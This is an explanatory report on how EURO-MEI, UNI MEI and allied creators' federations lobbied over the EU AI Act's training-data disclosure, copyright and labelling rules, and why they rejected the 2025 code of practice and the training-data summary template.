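# How EURO-MEI and other creators' organisations lobbied on the EU AI Act

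## Who is EURO-MEI, and what was at stake for its members in the AI Act?

EURO-MEI is a European federation of trade unions and guilds for people who work in film, broadcasting, theatre and the arts. From 2023, it joined federations of writers, composers, directors, actors, musicians, translators and journalists in lobbying over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Their complaint was about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train it on enormous collections of existing material, much of it copied from the internet. The federations' members had written, performed or filmed a good part of that material. The federations wanted developers to disclose what they copied, ask permission and pay.

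The final AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training material and to have a copyright policy, but it gives nobody a right to payment. Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future pointed to that gap at a union conference in October 2024, according to UNI Global Union's *How creative and cultural workers shape Generative AI* (2024). By December 2026 the dispute had moved to copyright law, which the European Commission was considering changing.

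### The federation and its names

EURO-MEI is the European region of UNI MEI, the media, entertainment and arts sector of the worldwide UNI Global Union. It is also part of UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions based in Brussels. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, UNI Europa has 320 affiliated unions, with seven million employees in 50 countries.

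More than 70 unions and guilds belong to EURO-MEI. UNI Europa's *Media, Entertainment & Arts* lists technicians, screenwriters, film directors and other workers in broadcasting, cinema, theatre and the visual arts among their members. When the unions held their general assembly in April 2022, UNI Europa put their combined membership at 200,000. UNI MEI as a whole claims more than 140 member unions and more than 500,000 people.

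The global body, UNI MEI, signed the joint texts on AI, although they address EU institutions. UNI MEI is therefore the right name for the signatory, and EURO-MEI for the European unions behind it and for their dealings with employers.

The EU gives those dealings an official form through "social dialogue" committees, in which unions and employers' associations from one industry meet regularly and can negotiate agreements. The committee for the audiovisual sector dates from 2004, and the European Commission lists four bodies on its workers' side: EURO-MEI and the federations of actors, musicians and journalists. Broadcasters and film producers are on the employers' side. EURO-MEI also takes part in the equivalent talks for live performance. Organisations must be representative to hold a seat, and Eurofound's *Representativeness of the European social partner organisations* (2021) found that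 EURO-MEI was, which supports its right to be consulted and its capacity to negotiate agreements for the sector.

This standing was of limited help with the AI Act. Eurofound (2020) names EURO-MEI among the bodies that the Commission consults under Article 154 of the EU treaty, but that article covers proposals on social policy, and the AI Act is mainly a single-market law. EURO-MEI had no guaranteed role in making it, so it joined other organisations in lobbying members of parliament and national governments.

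### The partners

Thirteen organisations of authors, performers and other creative workers, including UNI MEI, signed the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act* on 26 September 2023. Cineuropa reported that the same thirteen signed another statement in April 2024. The table lists the other twelve and the sizes they stated in 2023.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Stated size |
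|---|---|---|
| CEATL, European Council of Literary Translators' Associations | Literary translators | About 10,000 |
| ECSA, European Composer and Songwriter Alliance | Composers and songwriters | Over 30,000 |
| EFJ, European Federation of Journalists | Journalists in Europe | Over 320,000 |
| IFJ, International Federation of Journalists | Journalists worldwide | 600,000 |
| EGAIR, European Guild for Artificial Intelligence Regulation | Visual artists and other creatives; Italian comic book creators founded it | Over 20,000 |
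| EWC, European Writers' Council | Authors in the book sector | Over 220,000 |
| FERA, Federation of European Screen Directors | Film and television directors | Over 20,000 |
| FIA, International Federation of Actors | Unions and guilds of actors and other performers | About 70 countries |
| FIM, International Federation of Musicians | Musicians and their unions | About 65 countries |
| FSE, Federation of Screenwriters in Europe | Screenwriters | Over 7,000 |
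| IAO, International Artist Organisation | Featured artists in the music industry | Not stated |
| UVA, United Voice Artists | Voice actors' guilds and unions | Not stated |

Adding these figures up would give a misleading total, because the EFJ is the IFJ's European organisation, the EWC and CEATL both have translators' associations as members, and several of the bodies count members worldwide. The signatories claimed only "several hundred thousand" members. They described these members as people who live from licensing and controlling the use of their work, voice and likeness, which fits a novelist or a voice actor very well but is a poor description of a large part of UNI MEI's membership.

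### Members with rights and members without

Copyright initially belongs to whoever creates a work, such as the screenwriter of a script or the composer of a score. For films, EU law makes the principal director an author and lets each member state add others. Actors and musicians have a separate performers' right, which covers the copying of their recorded performances. Most technicians, such as lighting technicians, sound assistants and stagehands, have neither right. They work for a wage or a fee and generally keep no legal claim on the finished production.

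The boundary between technicians and authors is contested. Cinematographers' work is both technical and artistic, and their international federation, IMAGO (2026), reaffirmed at its general assembly in Vienna in March 2026 that they are authors of audiovisual works and should be recognised as such.

Suppose an AI developer copies a television drama to train a video generator. If the developer discloses this, the writer, director and actors learn that their work was used and can object or negotiate. A licensing requirement would let them refuse, or set conditions on what the developer may do and for how long. Payment would give them income from a use that currently earns them nothing. However, they commonly sign many of their rights over to the producer, who then grants the licence, and their share of the money depends on their contract or their union's agreement. Actors also worry that a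 system can imitate their voice or face without reusing any particular recording. Copyright doesn't settle this, so they have to rely on personality rights and data protection law.

The lighting technician on the same drama benefits much less. She has no right that the developer could have infringed, so disclosure gives her no claim, and she cannot grant or refuse a licence. She receives none of the payment unless her union has bargained for a share.

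She does have an indirect interest. ACT, EBF, Connect Europe and UNI Europa's *Shaping GenAI for a Sustainable and Fair Services Economy* (2026) is a study that consultants wrote for UNI Europa and employers' associations in television, banking and telecoms. One interviewee, speaking from the producers' side, said that copyright lets producers recover their investment, and that they need this money to pay wages and start the next project. The argument is sound, but the money reaches the crew only if producers spend it on new productions and still need a crew to make them.

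That second condition worries technicians. The study puts technical and entry-level audiovisual jobs at higher risk of displacement, based on a 2024 report by The Animation Guild. The Guild is an American union of animation workers, so the evidence covers one branch of the industry in the United States and comes from a body with an interest in the findings. The study also reports early findings from the International Labour Organization that generative AI may complement audiovisual technicians rather than replace them. For people who hold rights in their work, it cites a forecast that creators will lose 21% of their revenues by 2028. The forecast is from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, which also has a stake in the issue. This evidence is not enough to predict with any confidence whether a job such as camera assistant will still exist in Europe in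 five years.

UNI MEI's statements reflect concern for both authors' output and working conditions. Johannes Studinger, who heads it, said at the October 2024 conference that AI should augment human work. "It is not acceptable that AI displaces the products of authors and creatives," he said, as UNI Global Union reported. He added that unions were already negotiating over the use of AI to plan productions better, which could save time and give workers more flexibility.

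Crews became a focus in March 2024, when UNI MEI's executive committee backed American film crews and their main union, IATSE, in pay talks with the Hollywood studios. In UNI Global Union's *The Global Community of Entertainment Unions Stands in Support of IATSE* (2024), the committee demanded that negotiations everywhere secure workers' consent, participation and full transparency in the development and use of generative AI. It also wanted workers to share in the gains. These demands are worded much like those of the copyright campaign, but they are pursued through collective agreements, which can benefit technicians who own no rights.

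The unions also see training as a remedy. Union leaders from 16 European countries met in Prague in January 2025 and discussed a draft report warning that generative AI casts doubt on the future of certain jobs. According to UNI Global Union's *Social Justice for workers behind the scenes* (2025), they made it a priority to identify the skills workers lack and set up courses to teach them.

So far bargaining has reached few people. ACT, EBF, Connect Europe and UNI Europa cite a survey in which only about 20% of service-sector unions had a collective agreement dealing with AI. The two European film agreements in the study, one German and one Italian, protect performers' voices and images. Bargaining is also difficult because the sector has many freelancers, and UNI Europa's *EURO-MEI, FIA, FIM and EFJ launch publication on organising freelancers* acknowledges that unions find them hard to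 organise.

EURO-MEI's members therefore had unequal stakes in the AI Act. Its writers and directors stood to gain directly from disclosure and licensing, while its technicians would gain mainly if stronger copyright kept money in European production or made AI substitutes more expensive.

### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Most of it sorts AI systems by risk, banning the worst uses and imposing strict duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Creative workers cared more about a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language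 and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), according to the text reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission's guidelines apply the same threshold to models that turn text into images or video, which matters to film workers.

The law took more than three years to pass, and its duties have arrived in stages:

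- April 2021: the Commission proposes the law. The draft contains no duty to disclose copyrighted training material.
- 14 June 2023: the European Parliament adopts its position, which adds transparency duties for the developers of large models. The German creators' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht, in *Formulierungsvorschläge für den AI Act* (2023), backs that text strongly and asks for additions.
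- December 2023: Parliament and the member states reach a political deal.
- 1 August 2024: the law enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties on providers of GPAI models begin to apply, as European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* records.
- 27 July 2026: an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce the GPAI duties.
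- 2 August 2027: models that were already on the market before August 2025 must comply too.

Between June and December 2023, negotiators for the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, where the national governments sit, worked out the final wording of the Act in closed meetings called trilogues. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) dates a key trilogue to 24 October 2023. The thirteen organisations published their September statement four weeks before it, when outsiders could still influence the negotiators, although they could no longer watch the negotiations.

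Two of the resulting duties concern copyright. Every provider of a GPAI model must have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that providers must write this summary on a template the Commission's AI Office issued in July 2025. The AI Office also enforces the GPAI rules, but for the first year they applied, it could not fine providers for breaching them. It gained that power in August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists both copyright duties among those that apply to all GPAI providers.

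The omnibus did not change this part of the timetable. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes long delays for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, and wider powers for the AI Office, but no new dates for GPAI models. The transition period for older models is the larger gap for creators. In August 2026, WSGR Data Advisor (2026) was still advising companies to check which of their models benefit from it. Developers of those models did their copying before any of these rules applied.

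### The text and data mining exception

Copyright law, chiefly Directive 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market (the CDSM Directive), determines when an AI developer may copy a work. The AI Act does not. Normally, anyone who copies a protected work needs the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the directive makes an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information. Anyone, including a company, may make copies for this purpose without paying for them, provided they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. For material that is freely available online, this reservation, known as the "opt-out", should take a form that software can read. A separate exception for research organisations has no opt-out.

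Suppose a screenwriter puts an old script on her website to attract work, and a developer's crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, copies it into a training set. If the exception covers AI training, which the coalition disputes, the developer needs no permission and owes her no money, because the script was openly available and she had not reserved her rights. If she had first put a machine-readable reservation on the site, the exception would not apply and the developer would need a licence from her.

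In practice, she may never have heard of the opt-out. If she sold the script to a producer along with the right to copy it, it is up to the producer to opt out. Another site may host a copy without the opt-out. She also can't see what is in the training set, so she can't tell whether a developer respected her opt-out. And an opt-out she adds in 2026 doesn't affect a model trained on her script in 2023.

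## What did the coalition ask for during the negotiations, and what did it get?

The coalition mainly asked that AI developers be made to disclose what they train on. The final Act requires this, though in much less detail than the coalition wanted. The coalition also asked that developers prove their training was lawful and that the Act leave out the TDM exception, and it got neither. It got part of what it wanted on the labelling of AI-generated content.

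### From labels to training data

The earliest joint text, ECSA's *True culture needs originals* (2023), dates from 9 February 2023. Six federations representing composers, writers, screen directors, actors, musicians and screenwriters signed it, but UNI MEI did not.

It dealt mostly with labelling. The Commission's draft required people who used AI to make a deepfake, meaning realistic but false images, sound or video, to disclose that the content was artificial. The Council had since added an exemption for any "evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional work". This exemption would have covered most of what the federations' members make, and the federations asked lawmakers to drop it. They also wanted producers to need an actor's consent to generate the actor's likeness for a film or video game. They complained that developers trained systems on their members' work without permission,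 but proposed no specific duty to disclose training data.

A different group made that demand two months later. In *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), from the German alliance Authors' Rights Initiative (Initiative Urheberrecht), 43 guilds and unions asked for "full transparency about the training material used" in foundation models, the term then used for what the Act calls GPAI models. They also wanted developers to show a legal basis for collecting and using the material. Some of their other demands were far more ambitious, such as making developers liable for everything their systems generate and barring them from running large search engines or social media platforms.

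Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Its new Article 28b, as quoted by the law firm Freshfields, required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their use of copyright-protected training data. In May, João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, had called an earlier wording of this requirement "impossible to comply with" (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, 2023).

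The creators' next joint statement came on 17 July, a month after the vote. Hasbrouck (2023), in *Authors’, Performers’ And Other Creative Workers’ Organisations Joint Statement On Artificial Intelligence*, circulated extracts from it on behalf of the National Writers Union in the United States. He describes the signatories only as "a coalition of European and international creators", so it is unclear from his description whether UNI MEI was among them. The statement paid new attention to copyright law itself. The signatories asked policymakers to clarify the TDM exceptions urgently. They said that creators could not make effective use of the opt-out because developers did not reveal which works they had used and it was hard to find out how to opt out.

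Two days later, twelve organisations from other parts of the industry, mainly representing publishers, record companies and producers, made similar demands in IFPI's *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations* (2023). They wanted developers to keep detailed records from the start of development, and the law to presume that a developer that failed to do so had used the material in question. This would have shifted the burden of proof from, for example, a songwriter who suspected copying to the developer, which would have had to show that it had not used her songs.

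The European Writers' Council (EWC) sent its own amendments to Parliament's negotiators on 18 July. Its *European Writers' Council (EWC) second Statement on the AI Act Proposal* (2023) argued that licensing could work only if the works used were trackable. The EWC therefore wanted the summary to cover copyrighted works "and the proof of legitimate use". Parliament's wording already covered copyrighted material, so the new elements were traceability and proof of legitimate use.

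### Why the coalition put disclosure first

The statement of 26 September 2023, which UNI MEI did sign, contains the coalition's central argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Before authors and performers can agree to a use, refuse it or negotiate a price, they have to know about it.
2. Developers copy this material from the internet without telling the people who made it. In practice, only the developer knows what is in the training set.
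3. Someone who is unaware of a use can't invoke the copyright opt-out against it, or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.
4. These rights are therefore empty unless the law obliges developers to disclose what they use.

The authors', performers' and other creative workers' organisations wrote that, without strict transparency, none of the existing protections had the "slightest chance to work". This goes a little too far, since outsiders do sometimes find out what is in a training set. The EWC's own July statement cites research that traced copyrighted books to piracy sites. But the argument is convincing on enforcement, because an individual translator or session musician can't count on a researcher happening to look for her work.

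A composer who learns that a developer copied her song can do nothing about it if the text and data mining exception covers the copying and nobody opted out. Disclosure would help her only if she also had the right to refuse or to charge, which is why the signatories asked for consent and fair remuneration alongside transparency.

In its September text, the coalition also asked for a wider duty than Parliament's, one that covered personal data as well as protected works. This mattered especially to actors worried about imitations of their voices.

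On labelling, the signatories rejected two exceptions. One was the Council's exemption for creative works. The other, in the European Parliament's amendments, required only an unobtrusive notice in evidently creative works, and no label at all where the use of AI was necessary for freedom of expression or of the arts. The coalition objected that the exception was so broad that labelling could become meaningless. The EWC's objection in July, that it gave human rights to machines, was weaker because the freedom belongs to the satirist or film-maker who uses the tool.

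### Would a summary be enough?

The most serious objection came from organisations that also wanted more openness. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, and Communia, which campaigns for the public domain, issued a joint statement with other groups on 23 October 2023. They supported disclosure of training data in general, including data that copyright does not protect, but opposed requiring developers to list every item. They considered this impractical, and unnecessary for carrying out opt-outs or assessing compliance with the TDM exception. They also feared that heavy obligations would drive out small and non-commercial developers and leave the field to a few large companies.

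The practical objection is strong against a list of copyrighted works and their owners. Copyright arises without registration, so a developer that has copied millions of web pages has no register to look up who owns them. The objection is much weaker against a list of web addresses, which a crawler can log as it collects pages.

Whether a full list is necessary depends on its purpose. A crawler can carry out an opt-out without one, because it can check for a reservation before it copies a page. Checking afterwards whether the developer complied is harder, and on this point Creative Commons and Communia were too optimistic. Suppose the screenwriter with an old script on her website reserves her rights, and the developer later names a huge web archive as one of its sources. She still can't tell whether her script was in the archive or whether the copy was made before her reservation.

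There were options between a short summary and a public list of everything. For example, developers could have let rightsholders search their records, or an authority could have held the records and answered queries. The coalition asked for "absolute" and then "maximum" transparency, which did not help its case, because neither joint statement set out what a developer would have to publish.

The technology industry opposed the duty altogether. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act Under Threat from Pointless Copyright Demands* argued that EU copyright rules already protected rightsholders from unwanted use, and that new requirements would harm European developers. But the coalition complained that its members could not tell when a developer ignored the existing rules.

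### November 2023: the threat of self-regulation

In mid-November it became uncertain whether foundation models would face binding rules. Germany, France and Italy had agreed on a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would write "model cards" explaining how a model works, its capabilities and its limits. They would face no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers broke the code. As described, the plan did not require developers to disclose whose scripts they had copied.

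The coalition replied on 23 November with *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (European Writers' Council, 2023). The published list of signatories has thirteen organisations, including UNI MEI, although Mangin counted "some fifteen" in *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. They are the same thirteen as in September, and CEATL (2023), the translators' federation, also called the signatories "the same collective".

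The signatories were "deeply alarmed" by the move towards self-regulation, and they made two requests that were not in the September text. First, they asked for strong record-keeping and proof that training had complied with copyright and data protection law. Second, they asked lawmakers not to mention the TDM exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, arguing that such mechanisms had "yet to prove their legitimacy and effectiveness".

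The coalition made the second request because an instruction to respect the opt-out in Article 4 implies that Article 4 governs AI training. If it does, developers are allowed to copy anything that nobody has opted out.

However, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI and copyright* argued, while the clause was still a draft, that making developers demonstrate compliance with opt-outs would put creators in a significantly stronger position to refuse or license the use of their work. Leaving the clause out would have meant giving up a usable tool, which the coalition was prepared to do to protect a legal position that courts might later reject. That was a questionable trade-off for a newspaper journalist whose publisher had already opted out.

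CMU's *Creator groups call for EU AI Act to retain strong transparency obligations* (2023) reported that record labels and music publishers agreed with the creators on transparency. Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, also wanted to keep practical obligations in the Act.

### What the final Act contains

Negotiators reached a deal in December after 38 hours of talks, and it kept binding rules for GPAI models. The table compares the coalition's demands with Parliament's text and the final law.

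| Demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | "Sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law" | "Sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" (Article 53(1)(d)) | Partly met: wider scope, little detail |
| Records and proof of lawful training | Developers document their use of protected data | Technical documentation, which the public can't see, and a copyright policy (Article 53(1)(a) and (c)) | Records partly met, proof not met |
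| No mention of Article 4 of the CDSM Directive | Article 28b(4)(c) has no reference to it | Copyright policy must "identify and comply with" opt-outs under Article 4(3) | Lost |
| Labels without broad artistic exceptions | Unobtrusive notice in creative works; no label where necessary for free expression or the arts | Unobtrusive notice in creative works (Article 50(4)) | Partly met |

The summary required by the final Act covers all training content, whereas Parliament's version covered only copyrighted data. Keller called this a clear improvement in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI*, because developers no longer have to separate protected works from public-domain material. The broader scope also brings the summary closer to the coalition's September request, since the content developers must summarise can include personal data.

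Recital 107, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts and officials read the Act, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 107*). Under the recital, a developer can name its main data collections and describe its other sources in narrative form, and the AI Office should take account of trade secrets. The summary's stated purpose is nevertheless to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights.

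Keller thought these high-level descriptions would be enough to show whether a developer had used lawfully accessible sources. That is true of whole collections, since every author in a pirate library has grounds for complaint if a developer names it, but the descriptions wouldn't show whether a single script in a web archive was lawfully accessible. The outcome is closer to what Creative Commons and Communia had asked for than to the coalition's demands, because it covers all content, requires no itemised list and leaves the method to the AI Office.

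The copyright policy requirement in Article 53(1)(c) was added late, and its wording improved slightly for performers. The December text that Keller quotes required a policy to "respect Union copyright law". In the final version, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers must comply with the law on copyright "and related rights", which include performers' rights. A recital adds that the duty applies wherever the training took place. The publishers and record companies had requested this in July, although Keller doubted whether it would be legally feasible.

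Even with a policy, the developer doesn't have to show a licence or an exception for each work, so a creator who suspects infringement generally has to prove it herself. The technical documentation contains more about training data, but developers prepare it for the authorities, and the Act exempts most open-source models from this duty. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, also points out that the Act binds providers of models, so an organisation that only compiles datasets for others, such as the German non-profit LAION, has no duty to disclose anything.

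The reference to Article 4 was the coalition's clearest defeat. Keller wrote that it "should put an end to this discussion" about whether the exception applies to AI training, but the coalition has never accepted that.

On labelling, the final Act dropped both the Council's complete exemption for creative works and Parliament's exception for free expression. A film containing a deepfake must disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. This answers much of the complaint from February 2023. The six federations did not get their consent rule, because Article 50 requires disclosure to the audience but not the depicted person's permission. Writers and translators gained less than actors. The labelling duty for text covers only material that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial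 responsibility for it. A publisher can therefore sell a machine-translated novel without a visible label.

By contrast, broadcasters, some of which employ EURO-MEI's members, have since lobbied for less labelling. According to EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), public and private broadcasters wrote to the Commission in June 2026 to argue that its draft guidelines on Article 50 defined deepfakes too broadly and would lead to excessive labelling of trusted media content.

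### How much of this was the coalition's doing?

Parliament adopted its disclosure duty on 14 June 2023, before the coalition's statements of July, September and November, so those statements can't have been the reason for it.

Earlier lobbying may have influenced Parliament's text. Quintais wrote in May that Parliament was considering the duty in response to increasing calls for transparency, and the guilds' April letter was one such call. *The EU jeopardises copyright system in an artificial intelligence hysteria*, by the law firm Turre Legal, which was hostile to the amendment, also points to strong lobbying by rightsholders' organisations behind the text. Both are outside opinions about rightsholders in general and are not evidence that UNI MEI had any effect.

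The February statement came early enough to influence the rules on labelling. But Parliament's Legal Affairs committee had already drafted labelling amendments by then, and the six federations were asking it to clarify them.

The coalition could plausibly still have helped to defend the duty in November, when three large governments wanted to replace it, but it was one of many groups lobbying. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Joint statement* (2024) shows that by February 2024 more than 200 creative-sector organisations were urging governments to approve the Act. When the thirteen asked for something that Parliament had not already proposed, such as proof of lawful training, they mostly failed. Most likely, they helped to protect a duty that others had written.

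In ECSA's *Joint Statement on Generative Artifical Intelligence and the EU AI Act*, published on 25 April 2024, the same thirteen organisations welcomed the Act as "a first step in the right direction" and thanked Parliament for championing the rules on GPAI models. They denied that the reference to Article 4 had extended the TDM exception. They wrote that even if the Commission and national governments implemented the Act properly, it would be only a "temporary fix" until EU law guaranteed transparency, informed consent and remuneration. They intended to watch the codes of practice and the AI Office's template, which would determine how much information a "sufficiently detailed" summary had to contain.

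## Why did the coalition reject the code of practice and the training-data template?

The coalition thought that both documents required too little of developers. Its case against the template is stronger, because a composer or screenwriter usually can't tell from a completed template whether a developer copied her work. Its case against the code was strong in February 2025 but weaker by July, because the final text addressed several of the coalition's complaints.

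### How the code came about

The AI Act says little about what a provider's copyright policy must contain. The code of practice spells this out and also has chapters on documentation and on the safety of the most advanced models. Providers may choose whether to sign the code, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the template is mandatory.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Culture Action Europe, a cultural organisation that took part in the copyright working group, puts the number above 1,400 in *Final AI Code of Practice published*. Two legal scholars, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, were responsible for the copyright chapter. The experts produced three drafts and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about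 two months late.

A provider that signs the code can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it, while other providers have to do so another way. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the final copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its duties under the Act, and does not amount to compliance with copyright law. A songwriter can therefore still sue a developer that has signed.

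### Three protests and a growing coalition

On 17 February 2025, fifteen creators' organisations wrote to Henna Virkkunen and Glenn Micallef, the commissioners for technology and culture, about the second draft of the code of practice. The letter was published as AEPO-ARTIS's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Twelve of the fifteen had signed the 2023 statements, counting the actors' federation, which now signed through its European group. The other three represent collecting societies, which license works and performances for performers, visual artists and audiovisual authors.

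The signatories complained that the draft code replaced legal obligations with "reasonable and proportionate efforts", favoured one technical method of opting out, and was more lenient towards small firms. They also objected to the draft template and to the drafting process, saying it was unclear who was taking part in it.

The third draft of the code came out in March, and by then the coalition was much larger. Thirty-eight organisations signed the statement of 28 March, which AEPO-ARTIS (2025) published. They included all thirteen of the 2023 signatories, as well as book and newspaper publishers, record companies, film producers and news agencies. They wrote that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft."

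Rejecting the code was risky. Developers would have had to have a copyright policy even without a code, and Article 56 of the Act allows the Commission to set common rules if no adequate code is ready in time. The signatories could hope that such rules would be stricter. But until the Commission wrote them, each developer would have decided for itself what its policy should contain, which would have done little to help a translator enforce her opt-out.

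The larger coalition had more political weight, but its members' interests differed. EURO-MEI's members negotiate their pay with film producers, and authors negotiate theirs with publishers. In February, the creators asked for fair remuneration whenever they authorised the use of their works, but the March and July statements don't mention pay for individual creators. The companies and the creators agreed that developers should need permission, but not necessarily on how to divide the money.

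On 30 July, forty organisations rejected the final code, the template and the Commission's guidelines on GPAI models. The two new signatories represented illustrators and the societies that license the copying of songs. The *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) called the result a missed opportunity and "not a balanced compromise", and asked the Commission to revisit the whole package. It also asked Parliament and the member states to challenge how the package had been produced. The duties on GPAI providers were to begin applying three days later.

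### The objections and the final code

Neither the March nor the July statement identifies a particular measure in the code that the signatories wanted changed. The February letter is more specific, so it is a better basis for checking what the drafters did. The table follows the letter's objections through the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) to the final text.

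| Objection to the second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access | Developers will not circumvent paywalls and similar barriers | Same commitment, with subscription models added (Measure 1.2) | Met |
| Developers merely encouraged to take account of known infringing sites | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude piracy domains | Developers exclude sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers (Measure 1.2) | Mostly met |
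| Preference for robots.txt | Developers follow robots.txt and make "best efforts" with other methods | Developers follow robots.txt, and other methods that pass certain tests (Measure 1.3) | Partly met |
| Exemptions for small firms | Separate performance indicators dropped, but all commitments vary with a firm's size | Only commitments to "proportionate" measures vary with size (recital d) | Mostly met |

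*Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, also found that several commitments had changed from "best" or "reasonable" efforts to absolute ones. The third draft had already made the commitment on paywalls firm, although its wording on piracy sites was still weak. The signatories' complaint in March that the drafters had "largely ignored or dismissed" their comments was therefore too sweeping even when they made it.

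The dispute over robots.txt is harder to settle. Robots.txt is a small text file that a website's operator places at the site's main address to list the parts that particular crawlers should stay out of. A compliant crawler reads it before collecting anything. The method was an obvious choice for the drafters because it takes little effort to use and crawlers already support it.

A robots.txt file protects a web address rather than a work, so a composer can put one on her own site but not on a streaming service or a fan page that hosts the same song. A session musician may not control any of the sites where her recordings appear. The file also sets rules by crawler, so a site operator who wants to stay in search results but out of training sets has to know what each crawler is used for.

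A label inside the sound file would suit the composer better, because it would stay with the song wherever someone copied it. Under Measure 1.3, developers must obey such labels if a European or international standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically up to date, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks. A developer can ignore a label that meets neither condition without breaching the code, but might still breach copyright law, because the code leaves rightsholders free to opt out "in any appropriate manner".

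Measure 1.3 also encourages, but does not require, companies with search engines to prevent an opt-out from directly harming a site's indexing. A newspaper that depends on search traffic may therefore hesitate to opt out, and its journalists have little say in the decision.

The February signatories argued that a firm's duties should depend on the capacity of its model, not the size of the company. This is persuasive for measures such as following robots.txt, which costs a small firm little. They also pointed out that lighter duties could mislead start-ups into thinking they had lighter obligations under copyright law itself. The final code largely avoids this. Only Measure 1.4, on a model's outputs, requires "proportionate" steps, so start-ups that sign have the same commitments as Google on paywalls, piracy sites and opt-outs.

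Measure 1.4 requires safeguards against outputs that reproduce training content in an infringing way. The third draft addressed the risk that a model "memorizes" protected content and repeatedly reproduces it. Communia (2025) recounts that the chair was reconsidering that wording because "memorisation" is a technical term without a legal definition. The new version no longer requires repetition, which helps a composer whose song a music generator reproduces even once. But a developer could probably comply by filtering outputs while leaving the song in the model. The measure also does not cover new music that merely sounds like the composer's.

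In one respect the final code is weaker than the draft the coalition had called unacceptable. The third draft committed developers who used datasets compiled by others to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the compilers' crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. The final code drops this measure and states only that copyright law continues to apply to this material. The draft commitment was modest, since it expressly ruled out checking individual works. But it was the only one aimed at a very common way of obtaining training data, and the Act itself doesn't bind the compilers.

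Measure 1.5 gives creators and their representatives, including collecting societies, a way to complain to a developer that breaks its commitments. Complaints must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which is hard for a composer who doesn't know whether a developer copied her song. The code gives her little help in finding out, because it only encourages developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy. For information about the training material itself, she has to rely on the template.

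### What the template tells a composer

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains how to complete it. How much a developer must disclose depends on where it got the material:

- **Public datasets.** The developer names and links to the large ones. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or audio, that it used. A general description is enough for the rest.
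- **Private datasets.** For material licensed from rightsholders, the developer states only that it has licences and whether they cover text, images, sound or video. It names other private datasets only if their use is publicly known.
- **Its own crawling.** The developer names its crawlers and describes their behaviour, the period of collection and the kinds of sites they visited. It also lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
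- **Other material.** The developer describes any user data and AI-generated data it used.

The developer also gives the total amount of each type of data, but only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one developer in that band may have used up to 10,000 times as much text as another.

Suppose two developers, one large and one small, each scrape the same 1,000,000 domains. The large one has to list the top 10%, which is 100,000 domains. The small one has to list only the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower, so it lists 1,000. A composer whose website ranks 150,000th appears in neither list, although both developers copied her music.

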